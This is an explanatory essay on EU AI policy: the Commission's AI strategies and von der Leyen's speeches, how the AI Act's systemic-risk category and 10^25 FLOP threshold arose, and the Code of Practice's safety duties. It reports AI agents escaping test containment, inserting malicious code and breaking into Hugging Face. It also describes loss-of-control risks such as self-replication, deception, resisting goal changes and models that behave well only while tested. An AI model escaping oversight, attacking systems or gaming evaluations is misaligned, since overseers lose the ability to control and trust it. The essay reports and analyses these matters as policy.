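In October 2025 the Commission presented two strategies for getting companies and scientists to use AI, including Apply AI, which covers industry and public services. The Brussels Times' *EU mobilises €1 billion to catch up on AI* (2025) reports that only 13% of European businesses had used AI the year before and that the EU wanted 75% to do so by 2030. The roughly €1 billion for the strategies, some of it from the EU's research programme, was to support projects including a cancer detection network, specialised AI models and self-driving vehicles.

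All of this makes sense given the AI that existed in 2025. Virkkunen, who presented the strategies, justified them by citing "enormous productivity gains", which a company can get from software that reads scans or schedules lorries. The adoption target also doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so a firm that uses it to draft advertisements counts towards the 75%.

If anything, the target suggests that the Commission expected AI to spread slowly. Someone who thought AI would soon do most office work as well as people would have little reason to worry that a quarter of firms might still have no use for it in 2030, unless they also expected firms to adopt it very slowly. Expecting slow adoption is reasonable, so the target is only modest evidence against the view that the Commission assumed AGI was near.

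The Commission's proposal for the 2028–2034 budget, adopted eight weeks after von der Leyen's forecast about human reasoning, is harder to interpret. It would put much of the money for new technology into a European Competitiveness Fund of about €409 billion. AI would share the fund with defence, space, clean industry, health and other fields, so the total doesn't show what the Commission expects from AI. Showing that AGI changed the total would require an earlier draft or an impact assessment in which the Commission gave AGI as a reason for the change.

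Von der Leyen had used her forecast to defend the budget's flexibility. The proposal would leave more money uncommitted at the start and allow loans of nearly €400 billion to member states in a severe crisis. A government confident that AGI was coming could set money aside for it in advance, for example to retrain accountants. Keeping money unallocated is a precaution for when one doesn't know what will happen, and it would be useful in a flood, a pandemic or a war even if AI made no further progress.

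By September 2026 von der Leyen was making a different argument about the budget. In the official text of her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), she said that "any modern budget needs new own resources", meaning revenue that goes directly to the EU. She called kick-starting the economy "our number one priority".

### From independence to "pace the frontier"

The two State of the Union addresses after the forecast treat AI very differently. In *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered on 10 September 2025, von der Leyen (2025) opened with the words "Europe is in a fight" and spoke of a free and independent Europe. heise online's *Resilience 2.0* quotes her as saying that European AI is crucial for Europe's independence. She said that the EU was "massively investing" in gigafactories, which the Commission had justified partly by AGI in April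 and which now served independence.

A year later she was much more worried about the technology itself. She told Parliament that models then in development would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned about models that help build more capable versions of themselves. Help Net Security reports that she cited, as an early sign of worse to come, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped the environments meant to contain them or inserted malicious code.

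She also mentioned a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

Her September 2026 warning was better supported than her May 2025 forecast because it cited events that outsiders had investigated. The forecast had given a date for something that had not happened and named no source. Those events are good evidence that companies can lose control of agents during tests, but weaker evidence about self-improving models, because an agent can escape without being able to design a better agent.

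For the danger of self-improvement, she again relied on chief executives and their call to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. She had used the extinction statement in much the same way in 2023. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the background. The week before, Amodei had asked AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported him. (Reuters describes von der Leyen as backing a "pause", but in the words it quotes she asked for a slower pace.)

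A chief executive's warning deserves somewhat more weight than his prediction of success. The prediction helps sell shares, while a slowdown in response to the warning would delay his own products. But a leading company can also benefit if everyone slows down, because its rivals are then less likely to catch up. Officials who took the warning seriously would still need to ask what the companies had seen in their own models, and whether an outsider could check it.

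Some critics thought the speech sounded like the companies. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's "pace the frontier" rhetoric "almost wholesale". In the 2025 letter, scientists had made a similar objection to her forecast. Von der Leyen had some evidence this time, which makes repeating the phrase a smaller fault, but she didn't say what "pacing" would require of anyone.

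Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had welcomed her extinction warning in 2023, found her "unusually direct" about the risks. But he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels had still not set firm limits or arranged for outsiders to test the strongest systems. He said it had also not explained convincingly how Europe would respond if nobody could show that people were still in control of a system. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to loosen the EU's digital rules.

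Uuk criticizes the weakest part of the speech. Von der Leyen promised to invite the main laboratories to a discussion, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, says will cover how public authorities can help them pace frontier AI development. The companies would therefore set the pace, with the EU's support. The next day, Euronews ran the headline *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Apart from its rules for models sold in Europe, the EU has limited means of slowing the leading laboratories, because most are American and President Trump had dismissed the alarm about AI safety.

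The joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others is more concrete and covers model testing, verification, early warning and security. Von der Leyen also proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that would include AI. These are all precautions, and a government that saw only a one-in-ten chance of dangerous self-improvement would still have good reason to test models with its allies. The tests would also find models that help criminals hack hospitals.

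In the 2026 address, von der Leyen said "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025. It is evidence against the idea that the Commission was planning for human-level AI. She compared the technology to the printing press, and her view is sensible for presses because a country can buy them and print what it likes. But it would be a strange view if machines were about to match people at most mental work, because a country that rented them from abroad would depend on their owners for a large part of its economy.

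### The industrial AI blueprint

Her emphasis had changed again by 30 November 2026, when she received a blueprint for industrial AI from Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission had appointed as special envoy in June. The blueprint followed up her promise, in the September address, of initiatives for high-value sectors. It proposes six, for health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. It also proposes four initiatives for the underlying technology, from models and their governance to computing power and chips. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) describes these as initiatives that the Commission "will develop" with industry, but ABC Color notes that the document gives the envoy's views and does not commit the Commission. The Commission has said only that it will study the recommendations, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează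 simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*.

Snabe thinks Europe is far behind on frontier models but could still do well at using AI in industry. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* gives figures from the blueprint. In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35, and Europe, including the United Kingdom, two. Two American data-centre sites were expected to have more AI capacity by the end of 2026 than all of Europe. About one in five European companies uses AI, but mostly for writing, marketing and administration.

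For 2030, he wants AI agents that design products and run production on their own to be standard in large engineering firms, which would require very capable AI. He also wants 7% of Europeans to use driverless vehicles, which looks modest if machines are about to match people at most tasks. The two goals are compatible, since someone has to build a driverless bus and a city has to approve it, however capable the software is. But the difference between them is a reason not to read a single forecast of AI's abilities into the whole document.

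The most ambitious target is for computing. Europe has under 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Snabe wants 15% by 2030. World capacity is growing, and even if it only doubled by 2030, Europe would need at least six times what it has now. In April 2025 the Commission had planned to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The two goals measure somewhat different things, but if world capacity doubled, tripling Europe's would raise a 5% share to only 7.5%.

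Von der Leyen said access to computing and models mattered, calling access to the most advanced models "paramount for our prosperity" and "a question of geopolitical power", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She said that if Europe relied on foreign AI, others would decide what it could use. She cited American restrictions on frontier models in June and a Chinese proposal for export controls in October, according to Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026). She added that Europe must be able to create tomorrow's frontier technologies as well as use them.

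That is hard to reconcile with what she had said in September. She might answer that Europe can profit most from using AI and still need some models of its own in case other governments cut off its access to foreign ones. The American restrictions predated her September address by three months, so they can't explain the change by themselves, though the Chinese proposal was new. Asking American laboratories to slow down is also somewhat at odds with saying, as she did in November, that Europe needs to build frontier models faster. Europe is so far behind that it could move faster for years without reaching the frontier, but the laboratories may not find this argument very persuasive.

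Snabe was due to report in March 2027 but delivered initial recommendations about four months early because AI was advancing so fast. This is the clearest case in these plans of the Commission changing a timetable in response to progress in AI. However, the Commission was responding to progress that had already happened, and it loses very little from an early report if that progress then stops.

### Two readings of the plans

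The Commission arguably now plans for very capable AI. It has mentioned AGI in a communication and cited AGI as a reason to build computing centres that cost billions. Its President has warned of models that improve themselves, treated access to the best models as a matter of power, and brought forward a report because AI was advancing so quickly.

A more cynical reading is that AGI is an exciting justification for industrial aims the Commission would pursue anyway. The EU has worried for years about depending on foreign technology. The justification for gigafactories has also changed, from AGI and autonomy in April 2025 to independence that September and geopolitical power in November 2026. The project continued throughout, so it probably doesn't depend on any one of these arguments.

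The cynical reading explains the spending better than it explains the warnings. Telling Parliament that the most advanced models may be dangerous and should come more slowly seems unlikely to persuade factory owners to buy AI. The changing justifications are also less suspicious than they look, because a government can have several honest reasons for a project and give different ones to different audiences.

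Neither reading covers what the plans omit. If the Commission assumed that machines would match people at most mental work within a few years, it would have to plan for what many Europeans would live on and what governments would tax when wages fell. In September 2026 it instead promised a Quality Jobs Act to develop skills and give workers a fair chance, which suits a labour market in which people still do most of the work. The Commission may be right to expect such a market, but then it would be wrong to say that it is planning for AGI.

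The Commission's decisions best fit a weaker assumption, that AI will keep improving quickly and that countries without access to the best models will suffer for it. That would be enough to justify gigafactories and a larger share of the world's computing, whether or not AI reaches human level by 2030 or any other date. The assumption could still be wrong, for instance if cheap open models turned out to be nearly as good as the best ones, so that nobody could gain much by restricting access.

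The Commission will review progress on the blueprint in March 2027. If it adopts the 15% target, it will have to find the money and electricity, and it should explain why Europe needs 15% and not 10%. An estimate based on what European hospitals and factories will use would suggest ordinary industrial policy. If the estimate included millions of AI workers doing people's jobs, the Commission would be planning for human-level AI, even if it didn't use that term.

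## How did the AI Act come to have a systemic-risk category?

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no systemic-risk category and no rules for general-purpose models. It would have regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and leaving most alone. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, writes that the Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, and that it was thinking mainly of models trained for a specific task. A company that supplied a ready-made model only had to cooperate with whoever built a product from it.

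The systemic-risk category first appeared in November 2023, in the last weeks of the negotiations. By then people had been arguing for two years about whether to regulate the models themselves, mostly over which company should do the compliance work.

### Fairness along the supply chain

Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, proposed that selling a general-purpose AI system would not by itself trigger any duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the text. Slovenia's examples of general-purpose AI included image recognition and translation, not AGI.

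This suited the companies that made such systems better than it suited their customers. Suppose a firm with ten employees builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of a large company's language model. The small firm would have to show that the tool was safe and fair, but only the large company would know what data it had used to train the model.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed instead that makers of general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses should meet some of the requirements themselves. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) quotes France's reason, "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", meaning the series of companies between the model and its final user.

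The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the French idea but left the Commission to work out the details later. Kutterer points out that a provider could have escaped the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) urged the Council to prepare the Act for technological change, because AI can progress very rapidly. OpenAI lobbied for less regulation. According to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023, the company told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

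### Parliament's "foundation models"

Parliament worked more slowly than the Council, so its members had time to take ChatGPT into account. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers.

The European Parliament proposed duties for developers of every "foundation model", which it defined as one "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. With help from independent experts, developers would have to identify and reduce the risks they could foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law.

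Parliament's main reason was again the supply chain. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* quotes a recital in which Parliament noted that companies can reuse each model in "countless downstream" systems, so one fault could spread to all of them. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) adds that Parliament was worried about "a lack of control". This referred to a company that builds on another firm's model and has no control over how that firm develops it, not to runaway AI. Parliament also mentioned the "power imbalance" between the two companies.

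Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, evidently also expected more capable models, though they didn't say how capable. In April 2023 they and ten other members answered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with a letter of their own. They found some of its statements alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI was developing quickly and needed serious political attention. They asked von der Leyen and President Biden to call a summit, and promised rules for foundation models that would steer "very powerful" AI in a safe direction.

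People could support these rules without expecting AGI. That same month, researchers including Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of talk about AGI, urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose models, arguing that these models were already doing harm. In June, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens and Renault wrote that Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

### Two tiers, and three governments against them

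The duties Parliament proposed would have applied to both OpenAI and a university spin-off. Spain, which chaired the Council from July 2023, proposed stricter rules only for the most capable models. In October it called these "very capable" foundation models and described their abilities as beyond the current state of the art and possibly not yet fully understood.

The Council of the European Union's note of 17 October 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, put foundation models on the agenda for the following week's trilogue, a negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, the negotiators agreed in principle on tiers.

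The agreement lasted about two weeks. Before a meeting on 14 November, Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several governments, including France's and Germany's, now opposed the tiers. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reported that Parliament's officials had walked out of the talks in protest.

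Italy, France and Germany then set out their case in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, and that the EU should not impose untested rules on foundation models. Under their proposal, developers would instead follow codes of conduct and publish a "model card" for each model, describing its abilities, limits and the results of any bias or security tests, with no penalties at first. The governments specifically rejected "a two-tier approach".

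The distinction between technology and application works well for a model that sorts job applications, because the harm depends on how an employer uses the results, but less well for a model that can help strangers write malicious code. The developer can test for that ability once, before release, while the thousands of firms that build on the model would each have to discover it for themselves.

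Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) says that the governments also acted under pressure from their domestic AI firms, the best known being Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe should regulate applications if it wanted "to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to DailyAI. Thierry Breton, the Internal Market Commissioner, accused Mistral of defending its own business rather than the general interest.

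These governments opposed the tier even though it would have applied mainly to American companies. The Decoder reports their explanation that customers might trust smaller European providers less if only large providers had to follow the code. That worry is plausible, since a hospital choosing between two models could well prefer the one whose maker has to answer to a regulator.

On 27 November, industry associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals had "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". The complaint was accurate, since the drafts were changing from week to week. The next day, a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would see an Act without rules for foundation models as a "historic failure".

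The Commission had already circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept the two tiers but relied heavily on codes of practice, as the three governments wanted. Taylor Wessing judged that it weakened the rules overall. The compromise also gave the upper tier a new name, models "with systemic risk".

### Where "systemic" came from

The term "systemic risk" comes from banking. When a bank fails, its creditors may lose money. The risk is systemic if the bank owes so much to other banks that they could fail too and whole economies could stop working. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites an EU definition of systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. EU law therefore requires the largest and most interconnected banks to hold extra capital.

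The Digital Services Act of 2022 applied the term "systemic risk" to the internet. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess and reduce such risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. Carey notes that the law never defines the term.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, suggested in July 2023 that the AI Act could follow the same pattern by singling out a few "systemic" foundation models. His article had "fairer competition" in its title.

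The AI Act followed that pattern. As Kutterer observes, it has some duties for all general-purpose models and further ones for a few, just as the Digital Services Act does for platforms. The drafters also borrowed from the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. That law lets a company argue that it doesn't belong in the top category even if it meets the numerical test, and the AI Act lets model providers do the same. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that disagrees with its classification has to go to court.

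The borrowing from other EU law is even plainer in a second Council of the European Union note, dated 28 November 2023, with the same title as the October one. Systemic risk was then defined partly by a model's impact on the EU market, which the note presumed to be significant once the model had 10,000 registered business users there. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number of business users, along with 45 million ordinary users, in its test for market power, which identifies the companies that control access to a market.

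Capability was the new element, since a social network with 45 million users comes under the stricter rules even if its software is ordinary. The November draft listed capability and reach side by side without making clear whether a model needed both. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a version from 6 December, no longer included reach as a separate test. Reach remained in the definition of systemic risk and among the factors the Commission may consider.

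One argument for putting capability first does not appear in the drafts. Kutterer describes a 2023 Commission study of Russian disinformation, which argued that the more dangerous a piece of content is, the smaller the audience it needs before the risk becomes systemic. A rumour might have to reach millions, while a workable recipe for a pathogen would only have to reach one competent person. By that reasoning, a model that could write such a recipe would be a systemic risk even with hardly any users.

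Carey and Kutterer find the term unsatisfactory. Carey argues that a financial crisis starts inside the financial system and that economists have real crises to study, whereas the risks of general-purpose AI come mostly from its contact with society and are still largely speculative. He thinks "systemic risk" in the Act is a placeholder for not knowing what the models will do. The 28 November draft supports him, since it says that these models may pose systemic risks because their "outputs may not be known and understood" when the models are released.

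Kutterer, who used to work on EU policy for Microsoft, objects that the definitions are circular. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, and systemic risks are the risks specific to high-impact capabilities. She adds that most of the dangers OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models. A strict reading of the definition would exclude these dangers, though the accompanying recital includes them.

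### Why 10^25?

The drafters chose the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training as a stand-in for "high-impact capabilities". A common estimate for a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

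Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3's training used about three hundred times the lowest of these. People who study the most advanced models supported the highest. A prominent paper of July 2023 suggested that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of computation, "for example 10^26 FLOP", might be dangerous enough to regulate. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about their training runs and safety tests above 10^26. The Council's draft of 28 November adopted the same number.

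With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the category would probably have been empty. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on 6 December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a figure. Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported using about 10^25 for a model it announced in November 2023. Most other models took far less. By the formula above, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^23.

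The 6 December draft lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 without giving a reason. The higher threshold would have prepared the EU for models that nobody had built yet, while the lower one meant the law would apply to GPT-4 as soon as the rules took effect. The European Commission explains in its published questions and answers that the figure is meant to "capture the most advanced models", which an early edition identified as GPT-4 and probably Gemini.

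After the deal, a Commission official told journalists that the rules had not been written for particular companies and that the threshold could go up or down as the technology changed, according to the TechCrunch report *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The rules name no company, but whoever picked the threshold almost certainly knew that it covered OpenAI and Google but not Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose models were then well below it. This may have made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept, though that is a guess based on the result.

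The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the one in the American executive order and attached heavier duties to it, since the order mainly required companies to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The negotiators reached their deal late on 8 December 2023. National ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, including the classification rule reproduced in *Article 52a* (2024). Three weeks later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the Act, said the legislation had almost collapsed for the sake of "European champions" and that "European regulators have been played". Parliament passed the Act in March.

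### Did the negotiators have AGI in mind?

The clearest reference to losing control of AI is in a recital that appeared in the 6 December draft and was kept in the final Act. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. The drafters attributed these concerns to "international approaches".

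The recital's phrase about control appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed at the British summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the recital's other risks come almost verbatim from a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. These include self-replication, weapons and a chain reaction that affects "an entire city". Self-replication had already appeared in the American companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023, which von der Leyen mentioned in her address that year.

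So the recital copies a list that its drafters' governments had just endorsed. The drafters presumably thought that loss of control belonged in the law, or they would have left it out. But copying takes little thought, and the same list includes discrimination and threats to privacy. The copied list is weak evidence that any of them had a view about when, or whether, a model would be able to copy itself.

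Commenting on the deal, Tudorache said that the Act would ensure that powerful models "do not present systemic risks to the Union" and that it protected small businesses. Benifei spoke of rights and freedoms, and Breton called the Act a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers. None of the three leading figures mentioned AGI in these statements, although politicians announcing a deal tend to talk about what is popular.

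In a private note to ambassadors, the Council's Spanish presidency explained that both the Council and Parliament had added rules for general-purpose AI to distribute responsibilities "more fairly" along the value chain. The draft attached to the note doesn't mention AGI in its definition of systemic risk or in its tests for the category.

Kutterer gives the debate about AGI a larger role. She thinks the way the Act connects capabilities with risks probably owes something to the rush to finish, the resemblance to the Digital Services Act, and the "vigorous discussions about existential risks" of 2023. She points to a growing community of researchers concerned with extreme risks, and to warnings from the leading AI companies. The history of the threshold fits her account, because the idea of regulating models above 10^26 FLOP came from people worried about dangerous capabilities in future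 models.

Fairness can explain why the Act has rules for general-purpose models, but not why it has an upper tier for the most capable ones. A small firm that builds on a mediocre model knows as little about the model's training data as one that builds on GPT-4, and needs the information just as much. To single out the most capable models, the negotiators had to believe that greater capability brings its own dangers, including some nobody has found yet.

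## How does a model enter the category, and what must its provider do?

A general-purpose AI model enters the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it belongs there. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so a provider can usually tell from training compute alone whether its model qualifies. Providers of models in the category have four extra duties, which a voluntary code explains in far more detail than the Act does.

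The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since August 2026. Its first difficult case concerns AI agents that escaped while their developers were testing them, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models at that stage.

### Three definitions

Article 3(63) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition, which SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models.

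Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses training compute and type of output as a proxy. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, however much compute went into it.

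Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This relative standard specifies no particular skill, and it rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model.

Under point 65, a systemic risk is specific to those high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

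Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities, so a model can enter the systemic-risk category without anyone showing that it poses a systemic risk. Risk becomes relevant afterwards, if the provider argues that its model is an exception.

### The computation threshold

Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, the same estimate that gave GPT-3's total. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

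A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. With 400 billion parameters, training takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that the model belongs in the category. With 70 billion, it takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption doesn't apply. These examples are close to the 405-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024.

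The formula covers only the main training run, while Article 51 refers to the cumulative amount of computation. A recital explains that this includes other work to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning it or generating synthetic training data. The 70-billion-parameter model is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and lengthy additional training on mathematics and programming problems could close that gap.

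The Commission must change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because training methods or chips have become more efficient. It does so through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. It had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. That text includes the amendments from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law passed that month that postponed other parts of the Act.

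### What the threshold misses

According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Training computation was a reasonable predictor in 2023, when companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger, but it misses several relevant factors.

Efficient models can stay below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so V3's training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, was good enough to set off a sharp fall in American technology shares in January 2025.

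The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o3 preview did better on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it used more computation on each one. A company could sell the low-computation and high-computation settings as the same model, and both would have the same training total.

People who modify somebody else's model are mostly outside the rules as well. Under the guidelines, they normally take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original model's computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computation, which leaves the original provider to consider that danger before publishing the model.

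The threshold can also cover too many models. GPT-4 was the most advanced model of 2023 and is now far less capable than the best models, but its estimated training compute will always be above 10^25 floating-point operations.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a "handful of companies" made models with systemic risk and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. The number must be considerably higher now, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count for late 2026. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets, and a complete list would show how many there are.

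### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the capability condition, or once the provider knows that it will. A company plans a large training run months ahead and has to reserve the processors, so it will often know before training ends that the model will meet the condition. The Commission therefore depends on companies to calculate honestly whether their models qualify, although it can classify an unreported model itself if it learns of one.

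A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it has to show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk even though it meets the condition. For example, a company whose expensive training run went badly might submit test results far below those of the leading models. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category.

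The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII to the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
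- the computation used in training, or a substitute such as its cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
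- the number of registered end users.

The power to designate lets the Act cover efficient models like DeepSeek's, but officials must make a judgement and defend it, whereas the threshold only requires them to compare two numbers. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new reasons.

### The four duties

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they fall in the systemic-risk category. The rules also apply to American companies that want to operate in the EU, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*.

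Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
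4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft.

The article doesn't list the dangers, so a provider has to look to Recital 110, which isn't binding. The recital lists harms such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists factors that affect the risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily somebody could remove its safeguards.

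The recital draws on international statements for some of its more specific concerns, including models that copy themselves and problems of control. A model poorly aligned with human intent may pursue something other than what people wanted, and they may be unable to stop it. The recital also mentions misuse, hacking, the ability to control physical systems, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

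These rules do not specify how much testing is enough, or how dangerous a model must be before its provider should not release it. The Code of Practice is supposed to specify both.

### The Code's safety chapter

The Code appeared on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. More than 1,000 experts contributed to the Code, according to ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks on GPAI Code*, an appeal made shortly before publication against lobbying to weaken it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, lists Yoshua Bengio among the nine chairs.

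A provider that signs must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, if a model makes them much easier or worse;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on power grids;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intentions or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving other AI models autonomously.

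The provider must look for other systemic risks too, and the Code lists more than a dozen capabilities for it to consider as possible sources. They include hacking, knowledge of weapons, persuasion, using tools and controlling machines. Others concern how well a model could act without people, such as whether it can work autonomously, plan far ahead, learn new tasks, escape human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. The list also covers whether a model can tell when somebody is testing it. A model that can tell could behave well only until the test is over, so a good result would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

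A separate list covers propensities, which are what a model tends to do. Testers need to find out both what a model can do and what it tends to do, because it may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so, or it may lie often but unconvincingly.

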